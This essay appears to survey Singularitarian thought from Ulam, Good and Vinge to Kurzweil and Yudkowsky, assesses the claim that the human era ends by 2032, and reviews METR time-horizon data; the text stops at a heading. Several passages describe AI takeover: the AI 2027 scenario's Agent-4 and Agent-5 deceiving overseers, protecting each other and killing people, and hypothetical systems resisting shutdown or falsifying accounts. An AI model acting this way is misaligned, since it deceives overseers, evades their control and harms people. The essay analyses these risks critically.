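# Singularitarian views of superintelligence and the claim that the human era will end within six years

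## What singularitarians believe and where the view came from

Singularitarians expect a technological singularity, a point after which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world faster than people can predict or direct. In the stricter sense, they also think people should act now to shape it. Mathematicians discussed versions of the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named it in the early 1980s. By 2026, the heads of several AI companies were using the term to describe the present. Many who hold the view expect the singularity to end the human era, meaning that people would no longer decide what happens on Earth. Those with the shortest timelines expect this within about six years.

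### The vocabulary

Officials who draft a ten-year energy plan assume that the engineers of year ten will use tools that today's advisers can at least imagine. After a singularity that assumption fails, because machines might invent, build and discard several kinds of power station before the plan is printed.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it cannot do other intellectual work, such as drafting a contract. A single system that could do the desk work of both a junior lawyer and a junior chemist would be a plausible candidate.

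Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all domains. In chemistry, such a system would be roughly as far ahead of a Nobel laureate as the laureate is of a schoolchild, and it would have the same lead over the best lawyers, generals and composers. Some writers use a higher standard, such as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who write of systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". A machine could outperform every individual person and still not meet that standard.

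Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It would be fast if a machine as capable as a good engineer appeared in January and one far beyond every engineer appeared in March, and slow if the second machine took another twenty years.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers, or humanity, want. Suppose a company tells a system to raise its reported profits, and the system does so by falsifying the accounts. However skilfully it did the task, the system is misaligned, because the owners wanted the company to make more money.

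### From an obituary to a forecast

The expectation that machines would overtake people is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down. For example, the values of 1/x grow without limit as x approaches zero, and the function has no value at zero. Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, a founder of game theory and modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race",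 after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

That sentence is the only record of the conversation. It doesn't mention a machine smarter than a person, and its grammar leaves unclear whether Ulam or von Neumann used the word "singularity". On the next page, Ulam writes that von Neumann had guessed well about the course of the Second World War, but had also thought that another calamity, which never came, was extremely likely almost immediately afterwards.

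The mechanism came from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

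Good's best-known line is that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a 1959 report he had written that the outcome might be Utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Even so, his 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building the machine early. He thought someone would probably do so within the twentieth century, and he expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". His guess about neural circuitry has held up well, but the century ended without such a machine.

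Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, came to the subject through writing fiction. He could not write believable stories about the far future if minds greater than human ones were going to exist long before then. By his own account, he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he used it in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In the *Omni* passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

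Vinge later distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Both men expected a future that nobody could foresee, but Vinge thought only something smarter than a human being could produce it, while von Neumann, as Vinge read him, thought ordinary technological progress would be enough. Vinge thought that progress without superhuman intelligence would bring only a glut of technical riches.

The idea spread through *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk Vinge gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He opened by claiming that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived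 before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, and the end of his date range is about four years away.

Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might wake up together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might improve the natural human intellect. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. Software is therefore the weak point in the forecast, and he partly acknowledged this by saying that devising it would probably be a tricky process with many false starts.

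Almost all of the argument since then has concerned the first route. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, and he recommended work on human-computer chess teams, the internet and direct links to the brain. He had also hoped it would be safer, but he conceded in the magazine version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), that it might not be. Enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", with an evolved taste for deadly competition that a mind built from scratch might lack.

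His phrase about the end of the human era covers more than extinction. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he said the closest analogy was the rise of humans within the animal kingdom. Animals did not all die out when humans arrived, but they lost their influence over the course of events. In the 1993 essay, physical extinction is one of several possibilities, and the best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors.

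Vinge said the Singularity would not happen if the brain's computing power was far greater than most researchers assumed, or if the philosophical objections to machine minds were sound. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever develop a mind. He returned to this possibility in a 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

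### How the word came to mean an activist

Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 to mean anyone who believes in the concept of a singularity. He belonged to the Extropians, an early group of transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans beyond their natural limits.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wanted to build a movement, gave the word its narrower sense. In his own account, quoted in an Alignment Forum entry, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and Plus granted it. He wrote, "I define the term to involve activism". In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he defined a Singularitarian as a friend of the Singularity, someone who regards it as a secular, non-mystical event that is possible and good for the world, and who works to bring it about. He said he also wanted the document to give the community cohesion, to let people say "Singularitarians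 believe" with some precision, and to shape Singularitarians "by shaping the meme".

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, loosened the definition again and made the word much better known. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". He defines a Singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, whether or not they act on it. Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and in 2024 he reaffirmed both dates. He called the coming period neither utopian nor dystopian, but the book's subtitle is *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and he plainly looks forward to it.

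Yudkowsky helped to set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. (It now goes by the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) At first he wanted to speed the singularity up, but within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not bring benevolence. He turned from how to build powerful AI to how to build "friendly AI", a system whose goals would be good for people. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues state that the Institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil meanwhile announced Singularity University in 2009 with Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X-Prize. It sold courses to executives and aimed to teach leaders to apply fast-growing technologies to humanity's problems.

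By about 2010, "singularitarian" covered both people who wanted to hurry towards superintelligence and people who feared it would be a disaster. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong, last updated in 2013, gives a principled activist stance as the early meaning and lists looser meanings that had developed around it. Those who feared a disaster still fit the strict definition, since they expected a singularity and wanted to shape it, but they had dropped the assumption in the *Principles* that it would be good for the world.

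### Three theories under one name

Besides dividing over hope and fear, Singularitarians disagreed about what a singularity is, and in 2007 Yudkowsky sorted their views into three schools on that basis. A later forum post, *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, reproduces his text, which lists a core claim and a stronger claim for each school.

The accelerating-change school, led by Kurzweil, holds that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its stronger claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves that forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

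Yudkowsky named the event-horizon school after the boundary of a black hole and listed Vinge as its advocate. In this school's view, human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so the future will differ in kind from anything before it once technology improves on those brains. According to the stronger version, a person would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as a person must play chess at the level of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move. The future after superhuman intelligence is therefore absolutely unpredictable in this version.

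Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence-explosion school, which holds that because intelligence produces technology, a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The school's stronger claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were below one, the chain of improvements would die out, but above one it would grow like a nuclear chain reaction past the critical point and produce superintelligence before physical limits stopped it.

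The core claims of Kurzweil, Good and Vinge are compatible, but their strong claims conflict. Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory builds a machine as good at AI research as its own staff. A follower of Kurzweil expects existing trends to continue and can put a date on the next milestone. A follower of Good expects progress to accelerate sharply and doesn't trust any date extrapolated from those trends. If Vinge's strong claim is right, neither forecast is worth anything. Yudkowsky pointed to this tension in Kurzweil's own work, which extrapolates present trends past the arrival of superhuman AI, where Good expects a sudden acceleration and Vinge thinks prediction is impossible.

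Vinge's strong claim that the future after superintelligence is absolutely unpredictable also conflicts with his own abstract, which predicts that the human era will end. He could avoid the conflict by claiming only that we cannot predict how a superintelligence would achieve its results. A poor chess player cannot name Deep Blue's next move but can still safely predict that Deep Blue will win, so ignorance of the means does not rule out a confident forecast of the result. Everyone who warns that superintelligence would displace people needs this weaker claim. They also need an argument for the particular result they forecast, which the black-hole image does not supply.

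The forum post argues that events have favoured the accelerating change and event horizon schools, and calls the intelligence explosion "interestingly wrong". Its author grants that scaling up AI models brings sudden thresholds, where a task goes from impossible to passable, but sees no sign that crossing one threshold sets off the next until the whole problem is solved. The author also thinks the Landauer limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer must use to erase a bit of information, would stretch any AI takeover over years. A commenter replied that such physical limits are too many orders of magnitude beyond present machines to settle how fast a takeover would be, and asked whether taking a week instead of a day would make an explosion any less of one. Another objected that it was too early to declare winners because no singularity had happened yet, which seems right. A slow singularity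 could still be dangerous, and the post's author put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at somewhere around 30 to 60 percent this century.

### Possible, near, dangerous

That combination, slow and dangerous, is easy to overlook because both admirers and critics tend to treat Singularitarianism as a single belief. It contains at least three, each resting on different evidence: that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, and that it is dangerous. Whether it is possible depends on what minds are and what machines can do, and whether it is near depends on rates of progress. Whether it is dangerous depends on what such a system would pursue and whether people could stop it, neither of which rising test scores can establish.

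People have combined these beliefs in most of the possible ways. Roger Penrose and John Searle, whose arguments Vinge called widely respected, disputed that machine minds were practical at all. In 1965, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was possible, probably only decades away, and necessary for human survival. Kurzweil thinks superintelligence is possible and on the whole welcome, but his date of 2045 is well outside a six-year window. Muehlhauser and Salamon say only that humans "may" create human-level AI this century and that an explosion "may" follow. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that human-level machines had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century but could come much earlier or much later, and that the outcome could be anything from extremely good to as bad as human extinction. An argument against one of these positions may not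 apply to the others.

In 2025 and 2026 the most prominent people to use the word "singularity" were running technology companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that AI had already passed the event horizon and that the takeoff had begun. In July 2026 he said that "we are now in the singularity", and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also claimed that it had arrived. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated its start to January 1, 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded and placed humanity in the "foothills".

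They may not mean what Vinge meant. Altman describes "one crazy exponential" with no single decisive tipping point, which is a description of accelerating change. Vinge required a greater-than-human intelligence that drives progress and carries events past human understanding. A person can fully accept Altman's announcement as a statement about how fast things are moving and still think the end of the human era is remote.

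Others kept the beliefs but stopped using the word. The Singularity Institute removed "Singularity" from its name, and the *Principles* ended up in a directory called "obsolete" on Yudkowsky's website. Many people think a singularity is possible without committing to any programme to bring it about. Some avoid the term because of its associations. The computer scientist Grady Booch, a sceptic, complained that it was so imprecise, and so full of "emotional and historic baggage", that it was hard to discuss rationally.

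## What it would mean for the human era to end within six years

Booch's complaint about "singularity" also applies to "the end of the human era". Vinge meant that people would lose their influence over events, which can happen while humanity is thriving, but most people who hear the phrase think of extinction. In the sense that covers both, the human era ends when people no longer decide what happens on Earth. The six-year claim is that this will happen by December 2032, six years from December 2026.

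### Four ways it could end

People could stop deciding what happens because they have died, because machines have suddenly taken control, because they have gradually handed control over, or because they have merged with the machines. Each case would look different in December 2032.

After extinction, no one on Earth would be left to answer a call from an astronaut in orbit, though the lights might stay on wherever machines ran the power stations. A catastrophe that killed nine in ten people would be the worst event in history, but it might not end the human era, because the roughly 800 million survivors might still run their own affairs.

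In a sudden loss of control, people stay alive, but governments and companies find over days or months that they can no longer stop or overrule their AI systems. An observer in 2032 might hear a president order a datacentre closed and then see it keep running, defended by weapons that the military no longer controlled. She might also notice nothing unusual, because the systems could avoid a fight by leaving presidents and generals in office. The loss of control would then become apparent only when somebody tried to overrule the systems.

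Gradual displacement has no such moment. Parliaments would still vote and company boards would still meet, but their members would approve plans that AI systems had written, and few would understand the reasoning behind them. They would do this because the firms and countries that insisted on human judgment had fallen behind. The observer would have to look for indirect signs, such as how often officials rejected a machine's recommendation, or whether a minister could explain her own budget. Two careful observers could disagree by a decade about when the human era had ended, which makes this the hardest version to test against a date.

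Ray Kurzweil expects humans to merge with AI, and he calls this merger the Singularity. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he keeps his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, and expects superintelligence during the 2030s. He thinks that by 2045 nanotechnology will let people connect their brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and expand their intelligence a millionfold. He bases the dates mainly on the exponential fall in the price of computing, an example of his "law of accelerating returns". After inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the book as it had in 2005, a doubling every sixteen or seventeen months.

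If humans had merged with AI by December 2032, the observer would find that the people running governments and laboratories did most of their thinking in datacentres. Kurzweil expects the merger around 2045, about thirteen years later.

It is also doubtful that his merger would end the human era. He writes that "we" will merge with AI and improve our minds quickly enough to adapt, so in his account people would still make the decisions, with much larger minds. A critic could reply that the original brain would do only about a millionth of the thinking in a mind a million times larger, and that whoever makes the decisions would then be a successor to people. This dispute is about what makes someone the same person, so observations in 2032 could not settle it.

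### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known story of how control might pass to machines within the six years is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read the scenario, including the American vice president.

In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that does the work of the best human coder, but faster and more cheaply. By August it has one that does the same for every intellectual task in AI research, and by December it has a superintelligence. Much of the speed comes from running many copies at once. In September, 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 think at about fifty times human speed and make a year of algorithmic progress every week.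 Agent-4 has also developed its own goals during training. The company's safety team finds signs of this but no proof, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials votes on whether to keep using the system, and the story splits in two depending on the result.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. The narrator says December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, although they could still have shut the AI down if they had tried. Life then improves for two and a half years. By 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and leaders lead in name only. In mid-2030 the AI that has replaced Agent-5 kills nearly everyone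 with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

In that story, the human era ends in December 2027 if the standard is human control, and in 2030 if it is human survival. An observer in 2029 would probably have concluded that the people worried about AI were wrong. By then the scenario's AI safety community is ridiculed for having predicted a series of disasters that didn't happen.

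In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers catch copies of Agent-4 in contradictory lies, shut it down and build weaker systems whose reasoning they can read. Superintelligence still arrives, in April 2028, but this time it seems to obey a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

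The authors call the scenario one of many possible futures and hope it does not happen, but they think it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. In December 2025 they published a new model that put superintelligence in 2034, outside the six-year window, and gave no date for AI domination, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. They have since revised their dates again.

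### Borderline cases

The human era could end even if the comfortable years of the race ending continued under a well-meaning superintelligence. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) rejects the doomsday predictions and argues that a superintelligence would have no need to rid the world of people, because they are so useful to it. That is a reason to doubt extinction, but not a reason to think the human era would continue, since people would be servants and no longer in charge, however well they were treated.

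Whether the human era had ended would depend on whether people could take back the decisions they had handed to a machine. If voters chose to put doctors back in charge of hospitals and the machine complied, people would only have delegated to it, as shareholders do to a very good manager. If it refused, the human era would be over, even if the refusal was wise and left everyone better off. If people kept the right to take back control but the machine could talk anyone out of using it, that would seem closer to an end of the human era than to delegation. In *AI 2027*, for example, even suspicious people often mellow after long conversations with the AI Agent-5.

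A superintelligence that obeys a few people is easier to classify. People would still make the decisions, so the human era would continue, even if nearly everyone had lost all say in what happens. Kokotajlo has warned of this outcome outside his fiction too, in a September 2026 post that appears in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He wrote that if companies managed to control their systems, they would have created superintelligences "obedient to the commands and values of a tiny handful of people".

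Oligarchy should be distinguished from the end of the human era because the two have opposite causes. Machines take over if attempts to make them obey fail, whereas a committee can rule through them only if those attempts succeed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues against the common view that everything depends on alignment, with failure permanently disempowering humanity and success letting it solve all its other problems. Obedient superintelligence in the wrong hands is a counterexample. Oligarchy can still end the human era if the rulers come to rely so heavily on the machine's advice that they no longer judge it.

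If engineers in 2032 had a superintelligence in a sealed datacentre, answered to their own government and could switch it off, the human era would not have ended, so news that someone had built a superintelligence would not show that the six-year claim was true. Confinement might not last, however. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, an AI adviser warns its owners that if they keep their systems confined while China deploys its own aggressively, China will gain an overwhelming advantage. Confining the system in one laboratory does little good unless every laboratory at the frontier does the same. Requiring the system to get permission is not enough either. In the race ending, Agent-5 still asks before it makes high-level decisions in 2028, and the authorities almost always agree.

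### The nearest dated statements

The six-year claim has no known author. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) opens with "We may be at the end of the human era", but gives no date and calls superintelligence "far from inevitable". Protothema's headline *Humanity may reach Singularity within just 7 years, trend shows* (January 2023) is a close match, but it is about the singularity rather than the end of the human era, and it uses "may" where the claim uses "will".

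Several better-known people have put dates on something similar. The writer Tomas Pueyo reported forecasting markets' predictions in *The Most Important Time in History Is Now* (2025). David Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, responded to a survey on human resilience by objecting that its questions assumed humans would continue to exist. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 with a public warning, which Forlini (2026) quotes and criticises in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Elon Musk made his predictions on a podcast, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*.

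| Who | What the date is for | By when | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pueyo, 2025 | AGI | about 2031 | a market's prediction |
| Krueger, January 2026 | AI surpassing people "across the board" | about 2031 | expected, "absent a course correction" |
| Coxon, September 2026 | extinction | end of the decade | "could" |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | extinction | 2036 | more than 10 percent |
| Musk, July 2026 | AI smarter than all people combined | about 2031 | flat prediction |
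| Musk, July 2026 | AI in charge of the world | 2036 | flat prediction |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | loss of control, then extinction | end of 2027, then mid-2030 | one of many possible futures |

Nobody in the table predicts that the human era will end by December 2032. Musk predicts that people will lose control, but four years after that. Coxon's date falls within the six years, but he wrote only about what could happen.

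A reader of Pueyo's article could easily mistake its six-year forecast for a claim that the human era will end in six years. The forecast is for AGI, which Pueyo defines as an AI that can do what most humans can do. Six months earlier, when the same forecast stood at eight years, he wrote about it under the title *What Would You Do If You Had 8 Years Left to Live?* That title presents the forecast date for AGI as a date of death, which the forecasters had not predicted. Another forecast in the article puts superintelligence by the end of 2029, about two years before the AGI it is supposed to surpass. Pueyo admits that the forecasts are not perfectly consistent.

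Krueger writes that AI is set to surpass people in roughly five years, and that humanity "could" then lose all power and go extinct, either quickly or gradually. He gives no date for this outcome and says it is not guaranteed, though it could be more likely than not. If he is right about the five years, everything else would have to happen by the end of 2032, not quite two years later, for the six-year claim to hold.

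Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting what other people think possible, but Forlini's headline presents it as his own claim, and she complains that he offered no proof or specific examples. His description of what insiders believe does have some support, because Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees, including Hubinger, had publicly confirmed parts of his account. Their agreement is good evidence that some senior researchers are afraid, but much weaker evidence about when anything will happen.

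Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A one-in-ten risk of death is grave, but survival is still the likely outcome, so a person can accept Hubinger's figure, think the companies reckless and still reject the six-year claim. His figure also covers ten years, and he did not say how much of the risk falls in the first six.

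Musk's dates help to separate the singularity from the end of the human era. In January 2026 he posted that "2026 is the year of Singularity", as Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* records, but he expects AI to take charge only in 2036. These dates are consistent if "singularity" means the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution, as it does in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). That moment would start a process, and people might still govern themselves through much of it.

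### The claim as four premises

These statements do not add up to a prediction that the human era will end by December 2032. Anyone who wants to defend that prediction has to argue for all of the following:

1. AI soon matches people at AI research.
2. It then improves itself to superintelligence within a few years.
3. Superintelligence takes control from people.
4. Nothing delays this past December 2032.

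The claim fails if any one of its premises is false. For example, if AI systems in 2032 write all the code in a laboratory but still need people to choose which experiments are worth running, research will be limited by how fast people can choose, and the self-improvement in the second premise will never properly start. General doubts about AI don't show that a premise is false. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Even if she is right, the first premise could still hold, because it requires only skill at AI research, and a system could have that while being bad at running a restaurant.

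AI might instead match human researchers on schedule and then improve slowly. In *AI 2027*, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes about four months, but the economist James Miller allows far longer. In Khan's podcast episode *James Miller*, he accepts Kurzweil's forecast that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030 but expects people to become obsolete only when AI is nearly god-like, around 2050. The six-year claim is false on his timetable, though he agrees with the people who hold it about almost everything else and gives a 90 percent chance that AI will eventually shove humanity aside.

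In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, AI reaches superintelligence early but follows the committee's instructions, so the claim that the human era will end still fails. The other ending has the same technology and nearly the same timeline, but people lose control. Measurements of how fast AI is improving could not be used to predict which ending was coming.

The last way the claim could fail is through delay. If a superintelligence took over in 2036, as Musk expects, the Singularitarians would have been right about what matters most, but the six-year claim would still have been wrong. People might also cause the delay on purpose. Rodriguez and Cox describe a newer scenario from Kokotajlo's team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the team presents as what should happen. In it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040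 after a decade of cautious work. Even a hostile machine might wait. Agent-5 puts reliability ahead of speed, because losing a few years would barely set it back and a premature attack might fail. An AI that reasoned this way could leave people alive well past 2032, although the claim would already have come true if the human era ends when people lose control.

Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, granted the ones before it, is committed to only about a 41 percent chance for the conclusion. The human era could end in another way, such as through a nuclear war, but that would not vindicate the Singularitarians. Gradual displacement is a more serious exception, because institutions might hand their decisions to AI that was cheap and competent but not fully superintelligent. This would require a lot of change in six years, since parliaments, courts and armies would all have to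 give up real authority.

The claim that the human era will end through a merger with AI needs a different argument from the claim that AI will take over. Both assume that AI will reach human level soon, but in a merger people are supposed to become superintelligent themselves, so superintelligence does not have to take power from anyone. The argument for a merger has to show that there will be a safe, high-capacity link between brains and computers, that enough people will use it for its users to end up running the world, and that those users will no longer be people. Proof that AI is about to escape human control would not establish any of these. It would count against Kurzweil's hope, since a superintelligence that had taken control would decide whether anyone could merge with it.

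## The argument from trends in AI capability

The premise that AI will soon match people at AI research has more data behind it than the other three. Its defenders measure how fast machines have improved and extrapolate to 2028 or 2030. Kurzweil extrapolated from the price of computing, but most forecasters now use measures of what machines can do, which bear more directly on the premise.

### From cheaper computers to better models

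Kurzweil set out his law of accelerating returns, the core idea of the accelerating-change school, in a 2001 essay of that name. He argued that each stage of a technology speeds up the next, as when engineers design this year's chips on last year's computers. He concluded that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He granted that progress in any single technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing again as the technology reaches its limits. But in computing he counted five technologies, each taking over from the one before: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. To predict when human-level AI would arrive, he estimated the brain's computing capacity and extended the price curve to the point where an ordinary budget would be enough to buy that capacity.

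The falling price of computing doesn't show when programmers will know what software to run. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to address this in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) by tracking "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Each factor had grown roughly threefold a year, so effective compute had grown about tenfold a year. He also counted gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model use tools or reason step by step before it answers. By his comparison, OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected a second jump of that size by 2027, and thought it plausible that models would then do the work of AI researchers.

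Other estimates of the inputs support him. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found in 2024 that the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Together, those rates increase effective compute about thirteenfold a year. The weak part of the essay is the comparison with schoolchildren, because GPT-4 could pass law exams and still make mistakes that no high-school student would. No one can work out from a ten-thousandfold rise in effective compute how much of a researcher's job the resulting model can do.

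### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed a more direct scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If a model's 50 percent horizon is two hours, it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may take much more or less time.

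METR's researchers began with a set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that took people anywhere from one second to 16 hours. They paid people with relevant expertise to attempt the tasks and timed them. They then ran each model on each task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write that curve is:

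P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model has a 94 percent chance of completing a one-hour task, an 80 percent chance for a four-hour task and a 20 percent chance for a 64-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore four hours. This horizon is more useful to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, though the model still fails one in five tasks of that length.

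### The measurements so far

| Model | Date | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

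OpenAI makes the GPT models and Anthropic makes the Claude models. The first four values come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models in January on a larger set of tasks. A correction to METR's method in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent.

The uncertainty around each value is large and has grown. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026), with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives two reasons for the uncertainty. METR has few very long tasks and has had to guess the human time for many of them. The best models also pass nearly all the tasks in the set, so the results barely distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR warns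 on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Estimates of the growth rate disagree too. METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible acceleration to a doubling every four months in 2024. On the January 2026 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. The old tasks gave 109 days for the same period, so part of the apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks.

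*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), one of two outside reanalyses of the data, allowed for errors in the human timings, including METR's omission of failed attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the horizons, unless METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for.

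In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks between two and 30 minutes long hardly differ in how difficult they are for AI. A model can pass through that range with little real improvement, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Frontier models crossed this range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which probably explains some of the fast growth in time horizons since 2024.

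But growth continued beyond the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 are both above 30 minutes, and the values in the table imply a doubling about every 113 days between them, which is slower than every 89 days and close to the four-month figure.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

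### A second scale, and tests that ran out

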